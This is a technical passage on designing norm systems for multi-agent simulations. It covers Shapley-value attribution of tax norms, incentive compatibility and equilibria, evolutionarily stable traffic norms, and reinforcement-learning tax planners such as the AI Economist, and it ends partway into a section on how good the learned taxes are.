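The searches described so far return whole norm systems. A designer may want to know which norms in a system produce the result, for instance before paying for more tax inspectors. Montes and Sierra measure this with the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s to divide what a group of players earn together. They treat the norms as the players and alignment as the earnings. In the tax model, the players are the four norms on tax collection, repayment, detection and fines.

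### An average over orders of introduction

One could measure a norm's contribution by adding it to a society without norms, or by removing it from the complete system. The two measures can differ widely because norms interact. For example, a fine has no effect on its own if nobody catches offenders, but the complete system may depend on it.

The Shapley value covers these two cases and everything in between. Suppose an authority introduces the norms one at a time, in a random order. Each norm changes the alignment by some amount when it arrives, and its Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders. For $n$ norms and a value $v$,

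$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[\text{Algn}(S_\pi(i)\cup\{i\}, v) - \text{Algn}(S_\pi(i), v)\right],$$

where $\pi$ is an order and $S_\pi(i)$ is the set of norms that come before norm $i$ in it. Many orders have the same set of predecessors, so one can also add up over sets $S$ that do not contain $i$:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[\text{Algn}(S\cup\{i\}, v) - \text{Algn}(S, v)\right].$$

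Four norms can be added in 24 different orders. A given norm comes first in six of them and last in another six, so its effect when added to a society without norms and its effect when added to the other three norms each make up a quarter of the average. Each of the six other possible sets of preceding norms has a weight of one twelfth.

### Removing a norm

Montes and Sierra remove a norm by resetting its parameters to those of a baseline norm system, which stands for having no norms. They cannot delete the norm outright because the simulation cannot run without a tax rate or a detection rate. In the tax model's baseline, all tax rates are 0, each wealth group receives 20% of the common fund, and the detection rate and the fine are 0. To remove the fine from a schedule, the program sets it to 0 and leaves the other eleven parameters at their tuned settings.

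Montes and Sierra recommend a baseline that leaves the society in its starting state on every simulated path, so the baseline's alignment is the grade of that state.

In any order of introduction, each norm starts from the alignment that the previous one left behind. The changes therefore add up to the difference between the complete system and the baseline, and so do their averages:

$$\sum_i \phi_i(v) = \text{Algn}(N, v) - \text{Algn}(N_{\text{baseline}}, v).$$

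The Shapley values thus divide the improvement over the baseline rather than the alignment itself. They would divide the alignment itself if the baseline scored zero, but Montes and Sierra argue that such a baseline would be hard to interpret. It would represent just enough regulation to reach a morally neutral outcome.

Game theorists call this property efficiency. The Shapley value is the only method of division that combines it with three others:

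- **Null norm:** a norm that never changes the alignment, whichever other norms are in force, has a Shapley value of zero.
- **Symmetry:** two norms that always have the same effect have equal Shapley values.
- **Additivity:** if a designer adds two value functions together, a norm's Shapley value for the sum is the sum of its Shapley values for each.

Efficiency is the most useful property in practice because it gives the numbers a clear meaning and helps check the arithmetic. The null-norm property helps find idle rules, though only in one direction, as shown below. Symmetry matters less, since two norms in a simulation rarely have exactly the same effect. Additivity would apply to a weighted sum of values, but Montes and Sierra multiply equality by fairness, so they set additivity aside.

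### The values in the tax model

The table gives the Shapley values for three schedules, each measured on the score for which the search tuned it.

| | Equality | Fairness | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax collection | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Repayment | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Detection | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Sum of the four | 0.61 | 1.52 | 0.83 |
| Alignment | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
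| Baseline alignment | 0.34 | -0.59 | -0.22 |
| Improvement over the baseline | 0.61 | 1.52 | 0.88 |

The sums for equality and fairness match the improvements. For the product, the printed values add up to 0.83, but Montes and Sierra report a sum of 0.88. Rounding could explain a gap of at most about 0.02, so at least one printed figure is inconsistent with the others.

Under the fairness schedule, repayment contributes about as much as detection or fines, although it applies to everyone, not just evaders. This supports Montes and Sierra's view that the schedule works partly by directing money away from the groups where evaders gather.

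The paper's reading of the equality column is less convincing. It concludes that the spread of wealth narrows as soon as people pay their taxes, because tax collection has by far the highest value. But in the first-round averages given earlier for the five groups, the Gini index between the groups is 0.32 at the start, 0.31 after everybody has paid and 0.21 after repayment. Similar tax rates reduce everyone's wealth in similar proportion, which hardly affects the index. Repayment lowers it much more because rich and poor receive similar amounts.

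Repayment's Shapley value is still only 0.03 because the baseline already contains equal shares. The value measures only the small difference between equal shares and the tuned ones, while tax collection's value includes everything that equal repayment achieves.

### A value of zero does not prove a norm idle

Suppose a subsidy attracts fraud unless there are audits. Alignment is 0 with neither norm, -0.3 with the subsidy alone, 0.5 with audits alone and 0.8 with both.

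| Order | Change from the subsidy | Change from audits |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy first | -0.3 | 1.1 |
| Audits first | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0 | 0.8 |

The subsidy has a Shapley value of zero because it lowers the alignment by 0.3 when added before the other norm and raises it by 0.3 when added after. Removing it from the pair would still lower the alignment by 0.3.

This cannot happen in a monotone norm system, where adding a norm never lowers the alignment, whichever norms are already in force. Since no change is negative, an average of zero means that every change is zero. Montes and Sierra tested for monotonicity by adding each missing norm to each subset of norms and comparing the alignments. The equality schedule passed, and the other two failed.

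They infer that repayment, detection and fines are null or close to null for equality. But in a monotone system, a low Shapley value is weaker evidence of this than a value of exactly zero. With four norms, the effect of removing a norm from the complete system has a weight of only a quarter in that norm's Shapley value, so the loss of equality could be up to four times the value. For detection, which has a value of 0.07, the loss could be as large as 0.28.

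Tax collection's contribution is zero under the product because its positive and negative effects cancel out. When tax rates are 0, the common fund is empty and fines are also 0, so the other three norms have no effect. Removing tax collection would therefore lower the alignment from 0.66 to the baseline's -0.22, a loss of 0.88. The norm adds the same 0.88 whenever it is added last, so its effects in the other orders must average about -0.29 for the overall average to be zero. That average is probably negative because taxes without effective enforcement enrich evaders.

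The same problem arises in machine learning, where researchers use Shapley values to estimate how much each input, or feature, contributes to a model's prediction. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) show in *Null importance* that positive and negative contributions can cancel, but they know of no evidence that this is common in applications.

The opposite error can occur when norms duplicate each other. If passport registration and an entry form each give a border authority all the information it needs, Shapley values assign each half the credit, although the authority could drop either one without loss. Raskutti and colleagues contrast Shapley values with leave-one-out measures, which compare the complete system with the system minus one element. A designer considering repealing a single norm needs the leave-one-out figure, which also takes far less computation.

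### The choice of baseline

Montes and Sierra offer no systematic way to find a baseline, and more than one baseline meets the condition they recommend. When tax rates are 0, the society stays as it started, whatever the repayment shares, detection rate and fine. A baseline that gave the whole fund to the richest group would therefore be equally acceptable. It would probably make repayment look crucial for equality, because the repayment norm would get credit for replacing a very unequal rule. A baseline detection rate of 44%, the same as in the equality schedule, would make detection a null norm. With either baseline, the four values would still add up to 0.61.

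Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, analyse the same construction for machine-learning models and call it Baseline Shapley. They observe that researchers often justify their methods by the Shapley value's uniqueness, although different ways of treating an absent feature give very different results. They prove that Baseline Shapley is unique under some extra conditions, but the user still has to supply the baseline.

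They regard this choice as useful flexibility as well as a burden. To explain a refused loan, for example, one can pick a baseline applicant of the same age, so that the explanation covers only things the real applicant could change. Similarly, a lawmaker could use the current law as the baseline, and the Shapley values would then divide the effect of a proposed reform. If no baseline stands out, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest averaging the results over several baselines.

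How the designer divides rules into norms also affects how much credit each norm gets. Suppose a society improves only if it has both taxes and enforcement, so each gets half the credit. If the designer splits enforcement into two norms, detection and fines, and all three norms are necessary, each gets a third. Enforcement as a whole then gets two thirds, although the society has not changed. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example in which listing a duplicate feature changes the credit of every feature.

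### Norm systems that nobody would enact

The average includes combinations that no government would choose, such as the fairness schedule's 72% tax rate with no attempt to catch evaders. Kumar and colleagues object to the equivalent practice in machine learning because testing a model on combinations of features that never occur together shows how it behaves on unfamiliar data, which may have little to do with its ordinary predictions. The objection is somewhat weaker for a simulation, which applies the same explicit rules to every combination. But a designer may still doubt whether a norm's effect in such unrealistic combinations should count towards its importance in a legal system that a government might adopt.

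*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues that some sets of features should not count. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Feige and Rowat, 2019) instead leaves out certain orders, such as those in which an effect comes before its cause. In the tax model, one might require tax collection to come first because the other norms depend on it. Its value would then be its effect without any enforcement, which is probably negative for fairness. If it had to come last, it would be credited with the entire improvement. Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior assumptions a significant limitation.

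Some critics reject any use of Shapley values to explain models. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that irrelevant features can receive credit while relevant ones receive none. *The Explanation Game* (2025) replies that the problem is the function researchers use to assign a worth to each set of features, and proposes a different one. For norms, that function is alignment, so a norm that never affects alignment cannot receive credit. However, a norm can affect alignment and still receive no credit, as tax collection does.

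*InstaSHAP* (2025) answers the complaint about zeros by noting that a feature may contribute nothing for one input and substantially for others, so we should look at how its contribution varies over many inputs. A designer could likewise calculate a norm's Shapley value for many schedules. This would show whether taxes generally matter, but a government deciding on one schedule would still need the leave-one-out figure.

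Shapley values are also a poor guide to how a designer should change a norm. Kumar and colleagues describe a score that peaks when an input equals 1. At the peak, the input has a high positive Shapley value, yet raising it further lowers the score. Tax collection's Shapley value of 0.50 for equality compares the tuned rates with no taxes, so it doesn't show that raising them would increase equality. Kumar and colleagues also cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood such values but still relied on them to decide whether a model was ready for use.

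### Computing the values

Calculating each norm's contribution exactly requires the alignment of every subset of norms. Four norms have 16 subsets, so at 500 simulated paths per subset the calculation takes 8,000 paths, a small fraction of the work of the original search. With 20 norms, there are about a million subsets, which take about 500 million paths, and every further norm doubles the work.

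The usual remedy is to average over a random sample of orders. Sundararajan and Najmi also recommend storing intermediate results for reuse. With 20 norms, a sample of 1,000 orders involves at most about 19,000 norm systems, or 9.5 million paths. Alignment lies between -1 and +1, so a norm's effect in any order lies between -2 and +2, and the standard error from sampling the orders is at most about 0.06 and usually much smaller. The estimates still add up exactly to the estimated improvement over the baseline, because the norms' effects do so in every order.

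The simulations add their own error, which matters for values as low as the fine's 0.01. This error also complicates the test for monotonicity. For instance, a fine has no effect without detection, so adding one leaves the true alignment unchanged, but independent simulations may show a small drop by chance.

### When people would respond to the change

When the program removes detection from the tax model, the 190 law-abiding agents still pay their taxes. In a real society, some of them would probably stop. The model therefore includes the money that detection and fines take from evaders but not their deterrent effect, so it may greatly understate their importance. To include deterrence, a designer would need agents who respond to the rules, and would have to work out those agents' behaviour separately for every subset of norms.

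The legislator doesn't adjust the other norms after a removal either, so they keep the settings chosen for the complete system. A government that abolished fines might compensate by raising the detection rate or changing the repayment shares. Optimising the remaining norms again after each removal would show how replaceable a norm is, but it requires a new search for every subset.

One can also keep the norms fixed and vary who obeys them. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues do this in *Power in Normative Systems* (2009) with the Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power. Each combination of the other agents obeying or disobeying counts as one case, and an agent's index is the share of cases in which its own compliance decides between success and failure. Suppose a traffic rule prevents collisions only if robot A and at least one of robots B and C obey it. A's compliance is decisive unless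 B and C both disobey, which is three of the four cases, so A's index is 3/4. B's compliance is decisive only when A obeys and C does not, so B's index is 1/4, and so is C's.

A designer can use these figures to find single points of failure and, where possible, rewrite the rule so that it depends less on one agent. The figures measure how much the rule depends on A's obedience, but not whether A would gain by disobeying.

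## Will self-interested agents obey the chosen norms?

In the searches that produced the tax schedules, 190 agents always pay and ten always try to evade. Montes and Sierra made this assumption for simplicity and say that their method also suits agents that make decisions in complex ways. But a search run on obedient agents can settle on norms that self-interested agents would break. No agent in the simulation reacts to a 72% tax rate, so nothing steers the search away from one, or towards levels of detection and fines that would deter evasion.

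### Would the taxpayers pay?

The published settings allow a rough calculation of what self-interested taxpayers would do. Suppose an agent cares only about its expected wealth after the current round and ignores the repayment from the common fund. Let $c$ be its tax rate, $q$ the chance of detection and $f$ the fine rate. Paying the tax costs the agent a fraction $c$ of its wealth. An agent that evades loses nothing if it isn't caught, but if it is caught it owes both the tax and the fine, up to its entire wealth.

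Whether self-interested agents will obey the chosen norms depends on what the fine is a percentage of. Montes and Sierra write that a detected evader owes the original tax "plus the additional fraction given by fine". This more naturally means a fraction of the tax, but it could also mean a fraction of the agent's wealth.

If the fine is a fraction of the tax, evading has an expected cost of $q \cdot \min(1,\, c(1+f))$. The search limits detection to 50% and the fine to 100%, so under any schedule it could have produced, evading never costs more than the tax $c$, and it costs less unless detection and the fine are both at their limits. Under the equality schedule, evading costs 71% of the tax on average. With detection at 44%, the fine would have to exceed 127% of the tax to deter anyone.

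If the fine is a fraction of wealth, an agent has no reason to evade when

$$q \cdot \min(1,\, c+f) \ge c.$$

The table compares the two costs as percentages of wealth, with bold type where evading is cheaper.

| Wealth group | Equality: paying | Equality: evading | Fairness: paying | Fairness: evading | Product: paying | Product: evading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 20 | 36 | 1 | 26 | 2 | 24 |
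| Second | 29 | 40 | 30 | 39 | 79 | **31** |
| Middle | 26 | 38 | 37 | 42 | 56 | **31** |
| Fourth | 35 | 42 | 72 | **45** | 65 | **31** |
| Richest | 27 | 39 | 66 | **45** | 59 | **31** |

Everyone would pay under the equality schedule. The two richest groups would evade under the fairness schedule, and everyone except the poorest group would evade under the schedule tuned for the product of the two values.

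The high tax rates make evasion worthwhile. An agent cannot lose more than it owns, so its expected loss from evading is at most a fraction $q$ of its wealth, where $q$ is the detection rate, however large the fine. A tax rate above $q$ therefore cannot be enforced against self-interested agents. Since $q$ cannot exceed 50%, no tax rate above 50% is enforceable.

Evasion would badly damage the fairness schedule. It would shrink the common fund by about 27% in the first round, because the two richest groups would pay an expected 45% of their wealth instead of 72% and 66%. There would also be at least 80 evaders, and the poorest group has room for only 40. The search found a fairness of 0.93, but fairness could not rise above 0 if the value function counted all the evaders. Montes and Sierra note that their fairness function would need changing if evaders outnumbered the places in a wealth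 group.

A designer could prevent this by adding two constraints to the search for every wealth group:

$$c \le q \quad\text{and}\quad c \le \frac{qf}{1-q}.$$

Together they are equivalent to the condition above. The search would then consider only schedules that such agents would obey, without simulating their decisions.

The calculation ignores the repayment, but this makes little difference because at most about 1% of an agent's own payment comes back to it. It also ignores that evading makes an agent richer, which may move it into another wealth group with a different tax rate and a different share of the fund. The middle group receives 42% of the fund under the fairness schedule, so an agent who plans ahead may prefer to stay there. The calculation also leaves out risk aversion, which may lead an agent to pay even when evading is cheaper on average, especially if detection would cost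 it everything.

### Equilibria when agents care about values

In this calculation, each taxpayer's best choice is the same whatever the others do. In many situations it isn't, and game theorists then look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, extend this idea to agents who want to promote a value, which may or may not be their own profit. Strategies $e_1^*, \dots, e_n^*$ form an alignment equilibrium if, for every agent $i$ and every other strategy $e_i$ it could use,

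$$\text{Algn}_i(e_i^*, e_{-i}^*) \ge \text{Algn}_i(e_i, e_{-i}^*),$$

where $e_{-i}^*$ stands for the other agents' strategies. Alignment here is an agent's average satisfaction over all the rounds, judged by its own value, instead of the grade of the final state. The strategies have Pareto-optimal alignment if no other combination improves one agent's alignment without reducing another's.

They tried this on the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect:

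| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 6 each | A gets 0, B gets 9 |
| A defects | A gets 9, B gets 0 | 3 each |

Each game lasts ten rounds. A player who values personal gain grades each round from -1 for earning nothing to +1 for earning 9. A player who values equality grades the two players' accumulated earnings from -1 if one player has everything to +1 if they have earned the same amount.

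In the first version, each player has a fixed chance of cooperating in every round. In the second, A reacts to the previous round, while B still has a fixed chance of cooperating. A can copy B's last move (tit-for-tat), defect only after both defected ("mostly cooperate") or cooperate only after both cooperated ("mostly defect"). A chooses its first move by coin toss. The table gives the reported equilibria, ignoring that first move.

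| A values | B values | Both have fixed chances | A reacts to the previous round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Equality | Any equal chances of cooperating | Both always cooperate |
| Gain | Gain | Both always defect | Both always defect |
| Gain | Equality | Both always defect | Both always defect |
| Equality | Gain | Both always defect | Both always cooperate |

Concern for equality alone is not enough to sustain cooperation when one player wants gain and the other wants equality. The player who wants gain defects, because defecting always earns 3 more. The player who wants equality then defects too, since that keeps both players' earnings equal. This outcome fully satisfies the player who wants equality, but it isn't Pareto-optimal, because mutual cooperation would be just as equal and would double the other player's earnings.

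Tit-for-tat changes the result when A wants equality and B wants gain, because B now earns more by cooperating. This change depends on B's limited choice of strategies. If B could count the rounds, it would gain 3 by defecting in the tenth, when A can no longer respond.

Montes and Sierra conclude that when two players value equality, any pair of equal chances of cooperating is an equilibrium, but this is only approximately true. In a single round against a partner who cooperates 30% of the time, a player who does the same earns as much as the partner 58% of the time, while one who always defects does so 70% of the time. Over ten rounds, having similar chances matters more, but matching the partner's exactly is still not generally the best reply. Both players always cooperating and both always defecting are exact equilibria. In the second version, Montes and Sierra list only mutual cooperation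 as an equilibrium for these players, but mutual defection also meets their definition if A plays "mostly defect".

### Adding a fine

That study imposed no norms, and Montes and Sierra left fines and taxes for later work. The effect of a fine on defection is easy to calculate for self-interested players. The table shows a player's expected earnings in one round.

| Player's choice | Other cooperates | Other defects |
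|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 6 | 0 |
| Defect, no fine | 9 | 3 |
| Defect, expected fine of 4 | 5 | -1 |
| Defect, 50% chance of losing the round's earnings | 4.5 | 1.5 |

Defecting earns 3 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so an expected fine above 3 makes cooperation the dominant choice. If the authorities detect 44% of defections, the fine must exceed about 6.8. A partner who wants equality will then cooperate as well, and nobody will pay the fine.

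In the last row, the authorities can take only what the defector earned in that round. Cooperating is now better against a cooperator, by 6 to 4.5, but defecting is still better against a defector, by 1.5 to 0, because a player who earns only 3 can lose at most 3. With the fine, the game has two equilibria instead of one, one in which both players cooperate and one in which both defect.

### Designing norms for an equilibrium

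Mechanism design, a branch of economics, starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested people will bring it about. The computer scientists Nils Bulling and Mehdi Dastani apply this idea to norms and sanctions in what they call norm-based mechanism design. The designer models the agents' possible actions and preferences, adds norms with their sanctions, finds the equilibria of the resulting game and checks whether their outcomes meet the objective.

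The designer can require that at least one equilibrium meets the objective, or that all of them do. If the objective is mutual cooperation, an expected fine of 4 satisfies both requirements, while a fine limited to the round's earnings satisfies only the first. A designer who doesn't know the agents' preferences has to repeat the check for every set of preferences they might plausibly have.

Searching for norms takes a lot of computation because it includes a search for equilibria. Perelli's procedures for enforcing equilibria, a related task, show how much computation this can take, but small cases such as Montes's game of two fishers are manageable.

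Other researchers specify what the agents should be able to achieve. In *Automatic Synthesis of Dynamic Norms for Multi-Agent Systems*, Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues synthesise and revise norms to meet an objective written in ATL\*, a logic for reasoning about agents' strategies. An objective could be that no group of customers can prevent another customer from ever being served. The norms are Mealy machines, which use a finite number of internal states as memory.

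### Norms that spread by imitation

A designer can let agents try rival norms and see which ones last, instead of calculating an equilibrium in advance. *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2017) does this with simulated cars. Its program detects collisions, as IRON does, but then creates several norms for the same situation and gives each one to an equal share of the cars. When two cars meet at a junction, the candidate norms are "never give way", "give way to the right", "give way to the left" and "always give way".

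The program records how well each norm works for the cars that use it. A car gets 0 for a collision, 0.7 for stopping safely and 1 for driving on safely. A norm's fitness depends on these rewards and on how often its users meet users of each other norm. The share $F(n)$ of cars using norm $n$ then changes according to

$$F_{t+1}(n) = F_t(n) + F_t(n)\left[f(n) - \bar{f}\,\right],$$

where $f(n)$ is the norm's fitness and $\bar{f}$ is the average fitness. Norms that do better than average spread, as they would if drivers copied successful drivers. In one worked example, half the cars never give way and half give way to the right. The fitnesses are 0.25 and 0.6, so after one step the shares are about 41% and 59%.

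A norm is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, a few users of any other norm do worse and so cannot spread. Giving way to the left is stable in this sense. If everyone does it, a car drives on in half of its encounters and stops in the other half, for an average reward of 0.85. A lone car that always gives way gets 0.7, and one that never gives way gets 0.5. One that gives way to the right gets 0.35, because it either stops needlessly or crashes.

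Morales and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of a crossroads on a grid of seven by seven cells. The cars took 54 rounds on average to settle on their norms, and the program identified 64 different situations that needed one. Where one of two cars had to stop, the population always settled on giving way to one side. Where both had to stop, as when an earlier crash blocked the way, they always learned to do so. Cars following another car kept a safe distance in 90% of cases and took the risk of driving on in the rest. (The paper's table reverses these two percentages, but its other results fit the version in the text.)

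The norms changed with the cars' preferences. When stopping earned nothing, the cars adopted norms of never giving way and avoided no collisions. When stopping safely earned as much as driving on, they always gave way and stood still indefinitely. With a reward of 0.7 or 0.8 for stopping, they avoided up to 93% of collisions.

Giving way to one side is stable, by the definition of stability, for any stopping reward strictly between 0 and 1. But with rewards of 0.1 to 0.3, the cars found the best norms in at most 73% of two-car situations. So a norm can be stable once everyone follows it without being easy to reach.

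To test stability directly, Morales and colleagues started 100 simulations with every car using one of the norm systems found earlier, then added cars with random alternatives in each of 400 rounds. The newcomers sometimes reduced the original system's share, but it recovered every time. This is good evidence that the norms survive scattered deviations. It would be a harder test if a large group switched together, because a car gains by giving way to the right once most others do.

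Morales and colleagues acknowledge that the method has a serious limitation for promoting values. Norms spread because they benefit the individual agents that follow them, so cars learn to avoid collisions only if colliding is against their own interests. A taxpayer usually keeps more money by not paying, so without sanctions, imitation would spread evasion even if the tax made society much more equal. Morales and colleagues planned to add sanctions for such cases.

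### Choosing among several equilibria

At junctions where one car had to stop, the simulated cars gave way to the right in 49% of cases and to the left in 51%. The two conventions work equally well, so a designer can announce either one, and drivers will follow it without fines if they expect others to do the same.

Other equilibria differ greatly in quality. In the prisoner's dilemma with the limited fine, mutual cooperation gives each player 6 and mutual defection gives each 1.5. Announcing that everyone should cooperate works only if the players expect others to listen. If the other player cooperates with probability $p$, cooperating earns $6p$ and defecting earns $4.5p + 1.5(1-p)$, so cooperation is better only if $p$ is above one half. Likewise, if players copy whoever earns more, a population moves towards full cooperation when more than half cooperate and towards full defection when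 fewer than half do.

Tax evasion can have a similar tipping point, but it doesn't appear in the tax model because the detection rate is fixed. Suppose instead that the authorities can catch at most 20 evaders in a round, under the equality schedule with the fine as a share of wealth. When only the ten habitual evaders cheat, detection stays at 44% and everyone else prefers to pay. If all 200 agents evade, the chance of being caught falls to 10% and nobody gains by paying. Both situations are equilibria under the same norms.

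Enough inspectors would remove the bad equilibrium. If the authorities could catch 50 evaders a round, each person would face a 25% risk of being caught when everyone evaded, just enough to make members of the poorest group prefer paying. With fewer evaders left, the risk for the others would rise until they paid too. In the good equilibrium, however, the authorities catch only four or five people a round, so most of this capacity would go unused. A government that judged its inspectors by the number of evaders they caught might then cut the capacity that deters evasion.

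When a norm system $N$ has several equilibria, the designer has to decide which of them to use in judging it. The cautious choice is the worst one:

$$\max_{N} \; \min_{e \in E(N)} \text{Algn}(N, e, v),$$

where $E(N)$ is the set of equilibria under $N$ and $\text{Algn}(N, e, v)$ is the alignment with value $v$ when the agents play equilibrium $e$. This is sensible when a bad equilibrium would do serious harm, though it may favour expensive enforcement. Judging by the best equilibrium is reasonable if the designer can reliably coordinate expectations, as with a rule about which side gives way. A designer could also simulate how agents learn, estimate how often they reach each equilibrium and average the results, but this works only if real agents learn in roughly the same way.

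Pareto-optimality does not always determine which norms to choose. For two players who care only about equality, always cooperating and always defecting both give a perfect score, although cooperating earns them twice as much. The designer needs a second value, such as total wealth, to choose between them.

### Obeying a norm and agreeing with it

Ajmeri and colleagues use "value-norm equilibrium" to mean agreement between norms and members' values, whether or not anyone could gain by breaking the norms.

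A system can have either kind of equilibrium without the other. If evading a tax would cost people more than paying it, they may pay even though they consider it unjust, which is a strategic equilibrium without agreement. Conversely, everyone may approve of a tax that self-interested people would evade, because each person would be better off letting others pay it.

High compliance is therefore weak evidence that people accept a norm. Ajmeri and colleagues point out that existing measures of compliance do not distinguish people who have internalised a norm from people who fear the sanction. If enforcement weakens, people who obey only out of fear have no reason to continue. Ajmeri and colleagues propose measuring disagreement for individuals, for groups and over time, using signs such as repeated violations, open challenges to a norm and people's sense of whether it is fair. These are plans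 for research, and the paper does not test them.

Ajmeri and colleagues want both norms and values to adapt. They warn that an organisation that keeps adjusting its norms to members' preferences may end up following passing demands, while one whose members never reconsider may need increasingly rigid or complex norms. They think a system can function well close to equilibrium, without perfect agreement, and that some disobedience may even be desirable.

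They suggest treating a pattern of violations as a sign that norms and values no longer match. The tax calculation shows why a designer should check the incentives first. Under the fairness schedule, with the fine set as a share of wealth, the two richest groups would evade simply because it is cheaper than paying, even if every member thought the tax was fair. The right response would then be lower rates or better detection, whereas people who reject the tax itself might keep resisting however well it was enforced.

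## How does reinforcement learning design rules for agents that adapt?

The taxpayer calculation in the last section tested schedules that a search had already chosen for obedient agents. With reinforcement learning, the agents can respond during the search. A program learns this way by trying actions, receiving numerical rewards and gradually making the better-rewarded actions more likely. The agents learn how much to work, trade or save for their own benefit, while a planner learns which rules give the best result for society.

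This is a bilevel optimisation problem, because one optimisation contains another:

$$\max_{\tau}\; W(\tau, a^*(\tau)) \quad \text{where} \quad a_i^*(\tau) \in \arg\max_{a_i} U_i(a_i, a_{-i}^*(\tau); \tau) \;\text{ for every agent } i.$$

Here $\tau$ stands for the rules, $W$ for social welfare, $a_i$ for the behaviour of agent $i$ and $U_i$ for its own objective, or utility. The rules are good only if welfare is high after the agents have adjusted to them. Behaviour recorded under old rules can be a poor guide to behaviour under new ones, a problem economists call the Lucas critique.

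### A tax on two workers

Suppose two workers earn hourly wages of 1 and 2. The planner takes a share $\tau$ of all income and divides the revenue equally between them. Each worker chooses hours $h$ to maximise income after tax and redistribution, minus $h^2/2$ for the effort of working. Half of a worker's own tax comes back, so the worker keeps $1 - \tau/2$ of each coin earned, and someone with wage $w$ works $w(1 - \tau/2)$ hours.

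The workers therefore earn $1 - \tau/2$ and $4(1 - \tau/2)$ before tax. Let equality be one minus the gap between their final incomes as a share of total income, which works out at $0.4 + 0.6\tau$. If the planner wants to maximise total income times equality, the problem becomes

$$\max_\tau \; 5\left(1 - \frac{\tau}{2}\right)(0.4 + 0.6\tau),$$

and the best tax rate is two thirds.

| Tax rate | Total income | Equality | Product | Product if hours stayed the same |
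|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.00 | 0.4 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 50% | 3.75 | 0.7 | 2.63 | 3.50 |
| 67% | 3.33 | 0.8 | **2.67** | 4.00 |
| 100% | 2.50 | 1.0 | 2.50 | **5.00** |

A planner that expected the workers to keep their old hours would tax everything. It would expect a score of 5 and get 2.5.

Letting both sides learn does not automatically correct this mistake. If the planner and the workers take turns adjusting to each other's latest choice, the planner always faces a fixed number of hours, so a higher tax always looks better and the tax rises to 100%. To find the best rate, the planner has to see how hours depend on the tax. One solution is for each worker to learn a rule that gives its hours for any tax rate, so the planner can try different rates and observe the response.

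### The AI Economist

The AI Economist, a planner that sets income taxes in a simulated economy, works this way. Zheng, Trott and colleagues presented the first version in *The AI Economist* (2020), then revised and extended it in a journal paper of the same name (2022).

In the simulated world, called Gather-Trade-Build, four or ten agents move around a grid, collect wood and stone, and trade them for coins. An agent can use one unit of wood and one of stone to build a house, which earns it between 10 and 30 coins depending on its skill. A simulation lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years.

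All these activities cost labour. An agent with $C$ coins that has done a total of $L$ labour has the utility

$$u = \frac{C^{1-\eta} - 1}{1 - \eta} - L,$$

where $\eta > 0$ makes each extra coin worth less to an agent that already has many. Its reward at each step is the change in this utility.

At the start of each year, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points. The bracket limits follow the US federal income tax of 2018, with one coin representing $1,000. Each rate applies only to the income inside its bracket. Under the US rates, for example, an agent that earns 50 coins pays 10% on the first 9.7, 12% on the next 29.8 and 22% on the rest, for a total tax of about 6.9 coins. At the end of the year, the simulation collects the tax and shares the revenue equally.

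The tax is a regimented norm, since agents cannot hide income. They can reduce their tax only by changing how much they earn and when. The planner sees market prices and the agents' coins and goods, but not their skill or labour.

In the main experiments, the planner maximises equality times productivity:

$$W = \left(1 - \frac{N}{N-1}\,G\right)\sum_i C_i,$$

where $N$ is the number of agents and $G$ the Gini index of their coins. The first factor is 0 when one agent owns everything and 1 when all own the same.

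A neural network chooses the agents' actions. It receives what an agent can observe, including the current tax rates, and returns a probability for each of 50 possible actions. The agents share one network but behave differently because their skills and surroundings differ. Without any instruction to specialise, the most skilled agents learned to buy materials and build, while the least skilled learned to gather and sell.

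### Why the training is unstable

Every time the planner changes the taxes, it changes the agents' rewards, so behaviour that used to be profitable may now lose money. The agents' learning also changes the planner's results, so a good tax schedule can look bad because the agents have not yet learned to build houses.

The start of training is especially risky because untrained agents do a lot of labour for little income. If random high taxes take most of that income, the agents may learn that doing nothing is best, and then no tax schedule can produce any welfare.

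Zheng and colleagues therefore introduce the difficulties gradually. The agents first train for 50 million steps without taxes, while the penalty for working rises to its full level. Training then continues for a billion steps with taxes, while a cap on the tax rates slowly rises. In the 2020 version, the cap rose from 10% to 100%.

They also use entropy regularisation to keep the planner's early choices close to random. Entropy, $-\mathbb{E}[\log \pi(a)]$, is high when a policy $\pi$ spreads its choices over many actions. They add it to the planner's objective to reward variety, and reduce its weight as training proceeds. Meanwhile, the agents experience many tax schedules and learn how to respond to each. This provides the kind of response rule that the planner needed in the two-worker example.

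The planner starts to optimise in earnest after about 30 million steps. When Zheng and colleagues reduced the randomness too quickly, the planner failed to improve, and even with the full procedure, welfare fluctuated widely early in training. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, puts the computing time at several thousand GPU-hours.

### How good are the learned taxes?

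Zheng and colleagues first tested the method where economists already know the answer. In a one-step economy, 100 workers each choose their hours, much as in the two-worker example. The economist Emmanuel Saez derived a formula for the best tax rate at each income $z$ in such an economy:

$$\tau(z) = \frac{1 - G(z)}{1 - G(z) + \alpha(z)\,e(z)}.$$

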